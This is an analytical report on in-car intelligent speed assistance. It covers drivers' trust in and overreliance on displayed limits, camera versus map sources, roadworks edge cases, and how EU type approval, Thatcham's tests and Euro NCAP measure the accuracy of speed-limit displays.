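None of these experiments showed a wrong limit on the dashboard while the driver controlled the car's speed, so the evidence on what drivers follow is still indirect. A simulator like the one in Leeds could easily test this, for instance by showing 50 in a 30 zone at one of forty limit changes and recording who speeds up.

Drivers will act on an in-car limit before they reach the sign it refers to. Payre and Diels (2022), in *Driving Behaviour and Usability*, showed 20 drivers the limits from overhead motorway gantries on a phone, with a short sound, either 250 or 500 metres before the gantry. Drivers adapted sooner when the number appeared earlier, driving slower when the limit was about to fall and faster when it was about to rise. The phone was always right in this experiment. If it had shown a higher limit that did not exist, some drivers would presumably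 have started to accelerate before they could read the gantry. A display that changes only as the car passes the sign gives drivers less opportunity to do this, because they have already had a chance to read the sign.

In *Effect of multiple traffic information sources on route choice*, another simulator experiment, drivers preferred descriptive information beside the road to instructions inside the car, and largely kept to their preferred source when the two conflicted. This is only weak support for the premise that drivers trust the sign, because the participants were choosing a route and may have preferred descriptions to instructions wherever they appeared. The conflicts did not reduce participants' trust in the information, so a driver who has noticed one error may be no more sceptical the next time.

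Trust also seems to affect how drivers respond to false information. *Choice of speed under compromised Dynamic Message Signs* examined how drivers would respond to fabricated messages on variable message signs, which are electronic signs with changeable content. Drivers with high trust in such signs were more likely to comply, while those who drove 16 to 20 hours a week were more likely to ignore the messages. These are stated intentions about roadside signs, and people may behave differently at the wheel.

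### Overreliance

Overreliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. It grows with every correct reading, because checking the display against the sign starts to seem like wasted effort. Even a careful driver may have stopped checking by the time the first error occurs.

In the Munich experiment, 8 of the 13 drivers who failed to intervene with the head-up display on never looked at the missed sign, compared with 3 of 14 without the display. Weißgerber and colleagues suggest that seeing what the system had recognised may have increased drivers' trust in it. Yet participants overall spent more time looking at the sign with the display on, and the six who intervened in both drives did so earlier with it. The display may therefore have helped attentive drivers but not the others, though the numbers are too small to be confident of this.

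Drivers can also come to rely on the absence of a warning. Starkey and colleagues cite a 2015 on-road study of a system that warned about unsuitable speeds and lane position. Drivers took curves more slowly with it but turned too fast at junctions, possibly because the system gave no alert there.

However, a simulator study by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, found no sign that drivers with ISA treat the limit as a target. According to eDriving's *Report finds drivers continue to adapt their speed even when using intelligent speed assistance*, they slowed down in fog and congestion as much as drivers without it. This is reassuring for the child on the school street, since drivers evidently keep responding to what they can see. It is less reassuring about the limit itself, because fog stays visible while it lasts, whereas a driver passes a speed limit sign in a few seconds and may then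 have only the display as a reminder.

### False warnings and the off switch

Displaying a limit that is too low reduces the driver's trust in the system. If the car reads a 30 sign on a slip road and the driver continues at the legal 50, an ISA system with a warning function will wrongly flash and then beep. On a daily commute, this may happen at the same place every morning.

Drivers who rarely speed have the most reason to think the warnings useless, because a larger share of the warnings they get are false. Suppose a system shows too low a limit on 5 of every 100 stretches of road, and a driver exceeds the real limit on only 2 of them while otherwise driving right at it. That driver gets about 2 justified warnings and 5 false ones, so roughly 70% of the warnings are false. For a driver who speeds on half of all stretches, the same system produces about 50 justified warnings and 2 or 3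 false ones. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any system that errs more often than its driver speeds.

Even correct warnings annoy people. The memorandum that the Council of the European Union circulated with the draft ISA rules describes sound as very effective but annoying. To limit the annoyance, both the flashing symbol and the sound stop after a while if the driver ignores them, so a driver who wants to speed can just wait. The Leeds experiment points to the same conflict between effectiveness and annoyance. The beep and the vibrating pedal slowed drivers in the 30 mph zone, yet Carsten and colleagues advised against both and found speed control alone the most acceptable choice. In New Zealand, too, participants were more satisfied with the silent versions of the app.

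Annoyed drivers can switch the system off, and those who speed on purpose have a further reason to do so. In *Would those who need ISA use it* (Jamson, 2006), drivers in a simulator and on the road engaged a voluntary system for about half their driving time. On the road, they were especially inclined to keep up with surrounding traffic. Starkey and colleagues add that drivers who said they enjoyed speeding used the system less, and that a long-term field study found the same.

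Recent European evidence on acceptance is broad but does not isolate the speed limit display. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance* (2026) draws on a consumer survey with almost 13,500 responses, with Germany, Austria, Denmark and Switzerland heavily represented. A system's precision influenced satisfaction and trust, which in turn influenced whether people used it. The survey covered adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, but drivers are probably no more forgiving of wrong speed limits. The headline figure in Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech Meant To Save Their Lives* (2026) is for safety technology in general, not for ISA.

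In June 2026, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research reported that three new cars frequently displayed wrong speed limits. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that all three at times showed limits that do not legally exist in the UK, including 5 and 100 mph. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Thatcham's concern that such errors may lead some drivers to turn the system off, and Auto Express quotes the stronger claim that they are exactly why people do so. This explanation is plausible, but the tests did not measure driver behaviour.

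### The missing figures from Article 4

Article 4 of the EU's ISA regulation was meant to supply real figures on how drivers use the system. Manufacturers must tell the approval authorities the share of driving time or distance with ISA on and off, the share drivers spend observing or overriding the perceived limit, and the average time the system stays on before the driver switches it off. The authorities had to pass aggregated data to the European Commission on 7 July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. The Commission was to use the data in an assessment due by the end of 2025.

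A search in December 2026 found no published Article 4 figures. The Commission may well have them, since the regulation requires the authorities to report to it but does not mention publication.

The figures would answer only part of the question anyway. Manufacturers must break down the on/off shares by type of feedback, which would show whether drivers switch off the beep more often than the stiffer pedal, but there is no category for a display alone. "Overriding" means exceeding the limit the system perceives, even if that limit is wrong. Someone who correctly ignores a false 30 and continues at 50 therefore counts the same as someone doing 80 there, and a driver who follows a false 80 counts as observing the limit. Under the preamble, manufacturers may also collect the data from test fleets or consenting customers, and people who agree to share their driving data may speed less than those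 who refuse.

Researchers cannot expect to reconstruct individual errors from the cars. To protect privacy, the regulation bars ISA systems from keeping data on specific speeding incidents beyond what Article 4, the function itself or other approval rules require.

### Ignored or trusted

The more drivers trust the display, the more good a correct number does and the more harm a wrong one does. For example, if the display is wrong at 10 of 100 changes of limit and drivers follow it 10% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, they follow 9 correct numbers and 1 wrong one. If a better system is wrong at only 2 of 100 changes and drivers come to follow it half the time, they follow 49 correct numbers and still 1 wrong one. If they follow it 80% of the time, they follow about 78 correct numbers and 1.6 wrong ones, so the more accurate system misleads them more often.

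That can still be a net benefit, because the number of correct displays grows much faster than the number of wrong ones. But a manufacturer cannot claim both that the display reduces speeding because drivers follow it and that its errors are harmless because drivers don't. The two claims are consistent only if drivers follow correct limits and reject wrong ones, which requires them to keep reading the signs. Drivers may reject an absurd limit, such as 100 on a school street, but the experiments give no good reason to expect them to reject a plausible one, such as 50 in a 30 zone.

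The participants in these studies were also not representative of drivers in general. Payre and Diels recruited students and staff at Coventry University, aged 21 to 50. Of the 24 participants in Munich, 19 were men, and the average age was 32. ISA-UK's *Results of Field Trial 4* reports a weak response to recruitment and several withdrawals, which left 19 drivers for the analysis. People who dislike being told how fast to drive are unlikely to volunteer for a six-month trial like this one.

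The roads were mostly easy to drive. In Leeds, no car ahead ever forced the driver to slow down, and in Munich the whole route was motorway. None of the experiments tested visitors unfamiliar with a country's implicit limits, who have the least to check the displayed number against. They also didn't test drivers who have had the same mostly reliable display for three years and are the most used to believing it.

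## Why a camera is needed when the map is missing or out of date

A speed limit taken only from a map is unreliable at roadworks. A crew can put up a 60 sign in minutes, but the car's map may still show the old limit of 100 after the work is finished. A camera can read the new sign the first time the car passes it. The camera misses other limits that a map can supply, so manufacturers typically combine the two.

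### What a map contains and what a camera can read

Explicit speed limits appear on a sign as a number, and implicit limits do not. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), a guideline written for the Traveller Information Services Association (TISA), adds conditional limits, which apply only at certain times or in certain weather or traffic. It describes cameras and maps as complementary. TISA (2026) released a free version in January 2026 and names the guideline's developers as the map maker TomTom, the Danish Road Directorate and BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute.

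A map can hold a limit for every stretch of road, with or without a sign, and fog does not affect it. HERE's *Supporting road safety* (2024), a white paper from another map maker, calls the map a "redundant sensor" when a lorry or heavy snow blocks the camera's view. It adds that some limits for commercial vehicles depend on weight or number of axles and appear on no sign. Highways News' *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers* also lists default limits that change at a border and signs hidden by foliage as cases where a map helps. But a map describes the road as it was when someone last checked it, and it only helps if the car knows which road it is on. HERE notes that satellite signals sometimes fail in tunnels and among tall buildings.

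A camera reads the signs currently beside the road, provided it has a clear view of them. The European Commission requires recognition only if the sign is in unobstructed view for at least one second, which at 130 km/h is 36 metres of road. Fog, heavy rain, snow and blinding sun are outside the requirement. Even with a clear view, the camera can make mistakes. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, warns about signs between the main road and an exit, and signs attached to other vehicles.

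A car can also receive the current limit by radio, either from the road operator or from other cars whose cameras have read the sign. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024), a draft of its 2026 rules for rating car safety, describes how cars can exchange warnings about hazards such as construction zones, either through a shared cloud over the mobile network or directly by short-range radio. Messages from other cars still depend on a camera, because some car has to read the sign first. A road operator can send the limit without one, but someone has to report a temporary limit when the crew sets it up and withdraw it afterwards.

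### Limits without a number

Cameras can read many implicit limits too, because the law often attaches them to a visible sign. The software converts that sign into a number using a table for each country. The European Commission lets the car detect the country automatically or the driver select it, and supplies a catalogue of signs with the number expected for each. In Belgium, for example, the sign for the start of a town means 50 km/h.

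The sign for the end of a Belgian town is harder to interpret because the speed limit beyond it depends on the region. The catalogue gives 90 km/h for cars but allows 70 if the system can determine the region. A car that cannot tell the regions apart may therefore show 90 where the legal limit is 70, and approval testers will count this as correct. A map with regional limits avoids this error.

A camera also cannot read the new speed limit from a sign with a crossed-out number, which only cancels the old one. The new limit depends on whether the car is on a motorway or a country road. The map stores the class of road, but a camera-only system has to infer it from an earlier motorway sign or from the look of the road.

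Sometimes a car has not passed the sign that sets the current limit. For example, a driver who buys a car from a dealer in the middle of a town has not driven it past the town entry sign, so the camera cannot detect the limit until the next sign. For a car that has already been driven, the Commission requires the system to keep the last perceived limit when the driver switches the car off and on again, unless the system can determine the limit afresh, for instance from a map.

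### How a changed limit reaches the car

When an authority permanently lowers a speed limit, the map maker has to learn of the change before it can update the map. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that EU rules that took effect in January 2025 require holders of speed limit data to make them available through national access points. Providers of traffic information services must use the data once their quality is good enough. The map maker HERE combines government sources with its own daily survey data and readings from cameras in customers' vehicles.

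Software then compares the new limit with the database. Most of this happens automatically, and HERE uses trained staff to review the small share of readings that the software cannot resolve. A final check looks for abnormal values, such as HERE's example of a 279 km/h limit. This check catches absurd numbers, but probably not a 50 where the sign shows 30.

The updated map must then reach the car. Digital maps consist of square tiles, and the NDS Association's *Working with NDS delta updates of map tile services* (2025) describes how a server can save mobile data by sending only the differences between the old and new versions of a tile. In the design HERE sells, the server sends the map to the car directly or through the carmaker's computers. Cars with onboard storage download the tiles around them and along the route, and can keep working offline. Cheaper cars fetch only the data for the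 road ahead and depend on a connection. Cars without any connection may need updates on an SD card or a DVD.

The free version of the TISA guideline gives no delivery time, but the interval between updates limits how quickly a change can arrive. The European Commission requires map updates at least once a year, and HERE recommends monthly ones. Euro NCAP awards one point for updates over the air at least every quarter, and two points if the car streams limits continuously. Some companies that act on the data find a quarter too long. EROAD's *Moving to fortnightly speed data updates* (2026) announced that the company, which monitors vehicle fleets, would update its speed limit data every two weeks from 7 September 2026, because outdated limits could cause drivers to be wrongly recorded as speeding.

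About 10% of speed restrictions in Europe change every year, according to Hodgson's *Learning the Lessons of the European ISA Mandate*. The table uses that figure to estimate how much of a car's map is out of date on average. It assumes that changes occur evenly through the year and that map makers process them instantly, so real maps will be somewhat more out of date.

| Update interval | Longest wait for a change | Average share of limits out of date |
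|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 12 months | 5% |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 1.3% |
| Monthly | 1 month | 0.4% |
| Fortnightly | 2 weeks | 0.2% |

Frequent updates therefore deal fairly well with permanent changes but help much less with roadworks. A yearly update may miss a three-month job, or arrive during the work and leave the car with a limit of 60 for months after the road has reopened. Streaming removes the wait for delivery, but the server can send a temporary limit only if someone has reported it.

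Manufacturers must provide free updates for seven years after the car's production date, although the owner may have to pay for mobile data, a storage device or the trip to a dealer. After that, they may charge a reasonable fee. They must keep the system's accuracy at the level required for approval for at least 14 years, but the Commission does not specify how to do this if an owner declines to pay. If a random 10% of limits changed each year, a map not updated from year 7 to year 14 would be wrong for about half of them (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%). The share would be smaller if the same roads kept changing. A car with a working camera would still read at least the numbers on new signs.

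### Map 100, sign 60, no end sign

Suppose a country road has a limit of 100 km/h, and the car's map shows it correctly. A 60 km/h sign marks the start of 3 km of roadworks, but the crew has forgotten the sign that should end the restriction. The next sign of any kind is 3 km beyond the works, at the start of a town. Suppose also that, under national law, the 60 km/h limit ends where the works visibly end.

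The limit shown to the driver depends largely on how long the system keeps using a sign after passing it. One combined system in the table keeps the 60 limit until the camera reads another sign, while the other goes back to the map's limit after 2 km.

| Distance past the 60 sign | Applicable limit | Camera only | Map only | Combined, 60 kept until next sign | Combined, 60 dropped after 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
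| Before the sign | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0–2 km, roadworks | 60 | 60 | **100** | 60 | 60 |
| 2–3 km, roadworks | 60 | 60 | **100** | 60 | **100** |
| 3–6 km, open road | 100 | **60** | 100 | **60** | 100 |
| After the town sign | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The numbers in bold are wrong. The map-only system displays 100 all the way past the crew, and a combined system that always used the map's limit over the camera's would do the same. The camera-only system shows the correct limit at the roadworks but then shows 60 for 3 km of open road. Adding a map does not help if the software keeps displaying the last sign's limit until the camera reads another sign, even though the correct limit is in the car's memory.

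If the software drops the 60 sign after 2 km, it shows the wrong limit for 1 km instead of 3, but this error is arguably worse than showing 60 on the open road. A driver who believes the early 100 may accelerate while people are still working beside the lane, whereas one who obeys the outdated 60 loses 72 seconds and annoys the drivers behind. Extending the distance to 4 km would cover these roadworks, but it would show a wrong 60 for 1 km beyond them and would still fail if the roadworks were 5 km long. Repeated 60 signs would help, because each one restarts the count. The software could also look for cones or check whether the cars ahead speed up, and the European Commission explicitly allows systems to use other vehicles' movements to anticipate a change of limit.

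In a country where a limit stays in force until another sign ends it, 60 would be correct on the open road and 100 would be wrong. The rule for resolving conflicts therefore has to vary by country, like the table of implicit limits.

The Commission's principle that a real sign with a number takes precedence means a system cannot always prefer the map. The principle does not settle this case, because the technical requirements set no distance after which a sign stops applying. The scoring of the 400 km type-approval road test gives manufacturers a reason to keep the sign for longer, which is also safer for the crew. Testers leave out stretches where the relevant sign is missing, unless the manufacturer asks to include them. The 3 km of open road would therefore not count against a system that still showed 60, while returning to 100 too early, inside the roadworks, would count as an error.

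Even a good rule for choosing between the camera and the map can fail at roadworks where the limit has dropped from 100 to 60. If a driver stops at a petrol station within the roadworks and restarts the car, a camera-only system must retain the 60 limit. A car that can determine the limit from its map is exempt from this requirement, so it may return to 100. If a driver instead joins from a side road beyond the 60 sign, the camera has not detected the sign and the map still has 100. Only a message from another car or the road operator can then supply the correct limit.

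### The question mark

Beyond the roadworks, the least misleading display might be "100 ?". EU rules require the question mark beside an assumed limit, which shows the driver that the number is a guess. The European Commission provides for it when the system has not perceived a limit because a sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous.

The software must detect that a speed limit is uncertain before it can tell the driver, and a camera cannot read a missing sign. A conflict between a 60 sign read several kilometres ago and the map's limit of 100 is a useful clue, especially if the cones have also ended. A map-only system inside the roadworks has no such clue and shows 100 without marking it as uncertain.

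### A test with signs missing from the map

The European Commission wrote one of the ISA approval tests to ensure that systems recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. The technical service, the organisation that carries out approval tests, chooses at least three different signs with numbers, including one on a variable message sign, and decides where to place them. Their positions must not be in the car's map when the test starts. On a public road, the chosen signs must also differ from those that normally stand there. If the local authority objects, the testers must run the test somewhere else.

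In the test, the car drives past each sign faster than the sign allows, with only one sign in view at a time. It passes if it shows every number correctly within two seconds of driving by the sign. A car will fail if it relies on its stored map or if its software gives the map priority over the camera when the two conflict. For all other numbered signs in the catalogue, the manufacturer can use documents to demonstrate compliance.

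The car does not strictly need its own camera, because the Commission also accepts real-time information from other vehicles. It allows those vehicles to drive the test route so that a car without a camera can receive their data. The technical service and the approval authority must first agree that this arrangement realistically represents what happens on the road. That condition is hard to meet if they take it seriously. Dozens of cars with cameras may pass a new sign within minutes on a busy motorway, but on a country road at night the first car past the sign may be the one without a camera.

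The test ends once the right number appears, so it cannot measure how long the system keeps that number. A separate test covers signs that end a restriction, and the technical service chooses at least three implicit signs for it. Neither test includes a missing end sign, and a system could pass both with any of the rules that read the 60 correctly in the table.

### Electronic signs

Variable message signs are the clearest case for a camera, because a map can store a gantry's position but not the speed limit it currently shows. Bosch's product page *Connected speed limit information* describes conventional maps as frequently outdated, particularly at LED signs and roadworks. Bosch addresses this with a service that continuously sends current limits to the car.

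These signs are also difficult for cameras. Many of them switch their LEDs on and off too fast for the human eye to notice, but a camera in bright daylight may expose each picture for only about a millisecond. If the sign repeats its cycle 100 times a second, that exposure covers a tenth of a 10-millisecond cycle, so part of the number may be dark. At 1,000 cycles a second, it covers a whole cycle. The European Commission's catalogue therefore specifies a refresh rate of at least 1,000 hertz for variable message signs. But the regulation governs vehicle approval and sets no date by which road operators must replace slower signs. Comparing several pictures can also help, since different parts of the number may be lit in each.

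LED signs pose another problem as they age, because some of their diodes fail. Johannes Kepler University Linz's *"SafeSign" for Road Traffic* describes a project with the Austrian motorway operator ASFINAG and the company RISC Software on whether software can still read such signs, as people usually can. Kia's manual lists illuminated signs among the circumstances in which its speed limit assistant may not work properly.

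Motorway gantries may also show a different limit above each lane, so the system must match the limits to the lanes as well as read them correctly. Euro NCAP's draft awards a quarter of a point for handling dynamic signs, including those at roadworks, and half a point if the system also assigns limits to lanes, compared with two points for streaming map data. The separate points for accuracy on the road also reward a car that reads the electronic and temporary signs on its route, but a manufacturer seeking points has more to gain from a data connection than from reading gantries better.

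### The map makers' case against camera-only systems

Map makers argue that a camera alone cannot meet the EU's requirement of a correct limit over 90% of the distance driven. Hodgson, an analyst at ABI Research, reports that some carmakers expected their existing sign recognition to be sufficient, then found that camera-only systems worked just 50% to 60% of the time. Hodgson also says that implied limits make up around 60% of speed restrictions in Europe. HERE states in a leaflet that camera-only systems will not reach 90%. In *Why quality of digital maps matters for Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) compliance*, an article for TomTom, Demuynck (2021) tells carmakers that approval requires both camera and map data.

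All of these sources have something to sell or a link to a seller. TomTom distributes Hodgson's paper, which includes a case study of TomTom's own work. Hodgson does not say which cars or roads the figure of 50% to 60% comes from. Demuynck's statement misdescribes the law, which sets a level of performance but does not prescribe the equipment. HERE's prediction has not held either, because Mobileye, one of the suppliers behind BMW's 2008 system, has since obtained EU-wide certification for a camera-only system.

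The 60% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts restrictions, while the approval test counts kilometres. By HERE's description, it also includes limits that follow from a sign without a number, such as a town entry sign, which a camera can read if the software knows the country. Older results do not suggest a huge gap either. According to TomTom's *ADAS Map Speed Limits*, camera-based systems averaged 2.4 out of 3 points for speed assistance when Euro NCAP tested 56 cars in 2019, and the only perfect score went to a system that combined camera and map. Euro NCAP awards these points for features as well as accuracy, so they cannot be converted into a percentage of correct limits.

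The stronger part of the map makers' argument concerns signs hidden from the camera. Even a better classifier cannot read a limit behind an overgrown hedge, but a map can easily supply it. Hodgson concedes that cameras are much better suited to roadworks and dynamic limits, although connected road signs and pooled data from other vehicles can also supply these. The European Commission agrees that combining the two is best, calling a camera, satellite positioning and a digital map together "the preferred option with the greatest reliability". It also lets manufacturers claim credit in the road test for correct limits on stretches that testers would otherwise leave out, such as those with a hidden sign, and mentions combined systems in particular.

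A car with both a camera and a map can still show the wrong limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes ISA as using camera and GPS data, and reports that the best of the three cars Thatcham tested was right at 90.3% of the points where the limit changed, and the worst at 74.3%. The results do not separate errors caused by misread signs from those caused by old map data or a poor choice between the two sources. The carmaker is responsible for that choice, since HERE supplies the map and the software that delivers it but leaves its customers to combine the map with the camera data.

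Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out values that are not speed limits in the country where the car is driving. This filter would have stopped the cars from displaying 100 mph in the UK. It would not correct a 60 that stays on the display after the roadworks, or a 100 that appears beside them, because both are ordinary legal limits.

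## What European type approval tests and what it leaves out

A car can pass EU type approval even if it shows the wrong speed limit, or none, for a tenth of the distance in its road test. The European Commission also requires tests with individual signs, including some missing from the car's map. Only the road test measures how often the perceived limit matches the applicable limit in ordinary driving.

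### 400 km with a pass mark of 90%

The car covers 400 km of public road on a single route that ends where it started. Stretches that the car repeats in the same direction do not count. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways (including expressways and dual carriageways) must each make up at least a quarter of the distance. At least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The testers can stop after 300 km if the result has stayed within plus or minus 5% over the last 50 km.

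The result is the share of the distance with a correct limit, which the regulation calls the true positive distance:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

Here d_total is the distance over which a road sign or a national limit set the speed limit, and d_correct is the part of that distance over which the car had the correct limit. To pass, the car must be correct over at least 90% of the distance overall and at least 80% on each of the three types of road. The table shows a car that only just passes.

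| Road type | Distance | Share correct | Correct limit | Wrong or missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 200 km | 96% | 192 km | 8 km |
| Rural | 100 km | 88% | 88 km | 12 km |
| Urban | 100 km | 80% | 80 km | 20 km |
| Total | 400 km | 90% | 360 km | 40 km |

Of the 40 km with a wrong or missing limit, 20 km are in towns, although towns make up only a quarter of the route. At an average of 30 km/h, those 20 km take 40 minutes to drive.

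The same car would fail on another permitted route. With 100 km of motorway, 100 km of rural road and 200 km in town, it would have the correct limit for 96 + 88 + 160 = 344 km, or 86%. The manufacturer agrees on the route with the technical service and the approval authority. The regulation rules out an "extreme route choice" that would decide the result by itself, but neither of these routes looks extreme. The technical service may also accept the manufacturer's own test data for parts of the drive.

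Measuring by distance gives motorways more weight than measuring by time would, because cars drive faster there. If the car in the table averages 120 km/h on the motorway, 70 on rural roads and 30 in town, it spends more than half of its driving time in town, where it does worst. Its driver would therefore see the correct limit only about 86% of the time, even though the car shows it for 90% of the distance.

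The test route can lie entirely within one country, though the approval covers the whole EU. For the other countries, the manufacturer submits documents that identify difficult situations and explain how the system handles them. If the car uses a map, the manufacturer must also assess the map's reliability throughout the EU. The technical service then judges whether these steps were reasonable and adequate, but no tester has to drive in the other countries.

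The regulation lets any manufacturer ask for up to 100 km of driving before the test to calibrate the sensors, and a system that relies on machine learning may get more, as long as none of it is on the test route. A classifier whose weights the supplier fixed before delivery gains nothing from the extra distance. The technical documents must describe the sensors and the map sources, but the regulation does not mention training data.

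### Stretches that do not count

The pass mark applies only to stretches where the signs are in good condition, clearly visible and unambiguous. The regulation does this by setting general conditions on signs and weather and by listing events that testers leave out of the calculation.

| Left out of the result | What this can hide |
|---|---|
| Signs with significant damage, such as fading, cracks or vandalism | A worn or sprayed 30 that people can still read but the car takes for an 80 |
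| Fog, heavy rain, snow and direct blinding sun | Errors at the times when the driver also sees signs poorly and has most use for the display |
| Signs partly behind leaves or parked vehicles, and signs that are tilted or rotated | An old limit that stays on the display because the camera missed the new one |
| Missing signs, and signs whose position would leave a newcomer unsure whether they apply | A car that adopts the limit of a slip road |
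| Signs with ambiguous or conflicting details about vehicle type, weight, time, weather, lane or direction | A lorry's limit shown to a car driver, or a school-hours limit shown at midnight |
| Implicit limits that a country changed in the previous 12 months | A car that still applies the old national rule |
| Very lifelike signs that do not apply, if the technical service agrees in each case | A car that cannot tell a real sign from a picture of one |

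Most of these exclusions make the test fairer. Without them, a car could fail because a van was parked in front of a sign, and another could pass the test on the same road after the van had left. It would also be unreasonable to expect a camera to read a sign that nobody can see. But drivers meet all these conditions, and a result of 90% does not measure how well the system works in them.

The exclusion of lifelike signs is harder to justify on these grounds. A speed limit sign printed on a roadside advertisement may be identical to a real one in the camera image, but a person understands from the surroundings that it does not apply. The car's failure to use those surroundings is a weakness of the system rather than a chance feature of the route, and someone could exploit it with a false sign. The exclusion covers only stationary signs, so a false reading from a sticker on a moving lorry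 should still count.

Kia's manual warns drivers about many of the same conditions, including dirty, bent or partly shaded signs and bad weather. It also says recognition may fail when the car is going too fast for the system to read the sign in time. The approval rules, however, require recognition over the car's full speed range, as long as the sign is in clear view for the required second.

Manufacturers can claim credit for correct limits on excluded stretches, which can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose testers exclude 40 km of a 400 km route, and the car is right for 322 of the remaining 360 km. That is 89.4%, a fail. If the car was also right for 30 of the excluded kilometres, adding them to both the correct distance and the total gives 352 out of 390 km, or 90.3%, a pass. This percentage doesn't describe a fixed set of roads, because it includes excluded stretches only where the car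 was right. Over the whole route, the car was right for 88% of the distance.

### A short error can be the dangerous one

The formula is based on how many kilometres the display is wrong for, not on how far the displayed number is from the right one. Showing 120 for 10 km of motorway where 130 applies lowers a car's score as much as showing 80 for 10 km of streets where 30 applies. The separate minimum for urban roads helps a little, since perfect results on the motorway cannot make up for very poor ones in town, but it does not distinguish between small and large errors in town.

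Low limits often apply over short distances, so missing them barely lowers the score. Suppose the 100 km of urban driving includes 60 school zones with a 30 km/h limit, each 300 metres long, and the car shows 50 km/h in all of them. It then shows the wrong limit for 18 km. If it is right everywhere else, it scores 82% in town and 95.5% overall, and passes without recognising a single school zone. Real systems rarely fail so consistently, but the test result would not reveal such a failure.

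In the test, a blank display counts the same as a wrong number, because neither adds to the correct distance. A manufacturer that cares only about passing therefore has an incentive to display a number whenever it has some chance of being right. A blank does less harm than a wrong number, however, because the driver knows that the system has not identified the limit. The required signal for an unknown limit does little to remove the incentive, because it applies to stretches that testers normally leave out.

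An earlier draft of the rules would have caught frequent short errors. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/...* (2020), in a copy marked up by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, also required a car to show the correct limit for a minimum share of the signs it passed. The Commission apparently set this share at 90%, and ETSC wanted 99%. The draft allowed no more than two false detections per 100 km. ETSC asked for map errors to count as well, because drivers do not care whether a false limit comes from the map or the camera.

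The final rules have neither of these requirements. Under the draft, a car could make at most eight false detections on a 400 km route. Under the final rules, it could display a non-existent limit 100 times, or once every 4 km on average, for 300 metres each time and still pass if it made few other errors. Those false limits would cover 30 km, or 7.5% of the route.

ETSC also objected to giving a car two seconds to show a new limit after passing the sign. According to its comments, the first draft had required the car to show the limit within 10 metres, which takes 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in two seconds. The final rules kept the two seconds for the tests with individual signs. In the road test, the displayed limit only has to change within a "reasonable distance" of the right place.

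### Three cars measured both ways

Thatcham Research has measured how much results by distance and by sign can differ on production cars. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, Thatcham's team spent more than three weeks driving a BMW i5, a Tesla Model Y and an MG ZS on a wide variety of roads. They covered a little over 4,500 miles in total. If the three cars shared the distance equally, each covered about 2,400 km, six times the length of the approval route. The results, published in June 2026, disregard delays of up to two seconds.

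| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Changes of limit it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | About 1 in 10 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 1 in 6 |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 1 in 4 |

All three cars showed the correct limit for more than the 90% of distance that the EU requires. The BMW and the Tesla are almost equal on that measure, but the Tesla got nearly twice as many changes of limit wrong, so its errors must have covered short distances. If each error had lasted until the next change, and errors had been equally likely on long and short stretches, the Tesla would have shown a wrong limit for about 17% of the distance, not 2%. Either the display was soon corrected, or most of the errors occurred where the limit changes at short intervals, as in villages and at junctions.

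The two cars rank in the opposite order by size of error. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW, when wrong, was much further off. Neither measure reflects the size of the errors. Larger errors are not necessarily more dangerous, because drivers notice them more easily. Judging the risk would require knowing how often each car showed a limit that was too high but still believable, and on which roads.

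Al-Ani suggests requiring cars to get at least 90% of changes right. The BMW would pass by 0.3 percentage points, and the other two would fail. According to Autocar, Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars, so the results may not hold for the other 90%.

Thatcham's test does not show that any of the cars should have failed approval. Thatcham is British, and the cars displayed limits in miles per hour, whereas the EU rules require a system to work on roads within the EU. The Tesla had particular trouble in the countryside, where Al-Ani said its map data was poorer, and such gaps may vary by country. If Thatcham counted stretches that approval testers leave out, the cars might score higher in an official test. Still, the cars did well enough by distance to suggest more that the approval test is too lenient at changes of limit than that these cars are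 unusually bad.

The MG did worst even though it apparently uses both a camera and a map. Euro NCAP says the hybrid version combines the two for fixed, variable and temporary speed limits.

Less systematic accounts also describe large differences between cars and frequent errors. Schwarzer, in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, describes wide variation in quality around the July 2024 deadline for ISA. The German motoring club ADAC reports in *Intelligente Assistenzsysteme* that frequent misreadings cause so many false warnings that more drivers switch the system off. Yan, Zhang and colleagues, at a vehicle inspection centre in Wuhan, China, report a more favourable result. The one passenger car they tested met the EU requirements, although it recognised the sign later at higher speeds.

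### Euro NCAP counts changes of limit

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary but influence buyers, and from 2026 they include accuracy at speed limit changes as well as accuracy by distance. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP's earlier testing covered about 60 miles on the road, supplemented by track tests. Euro NCAP rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the 2024 MG ZS and the 2024 BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5. In Thatcham's test, the MG got more than twice as many speed limit changes wrong as the BMW.

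The protocol that Euro NCAP published in October 2025 requires a route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries, with at least 20% of the distance in each. Euro NCAP chooses the route, and a test laboratory drives it. At least 10% of the driving must be at night. A car earns two points if it shows the correct limit for more than 80% of the distance and two more for its accuracy at changes of limit. The protocol gives the threshold for the second two points as "> 80 -10%", which could mean 70%. The MG's 74.3% would earn those points if the threshold is 70%, but not if it is 80%.

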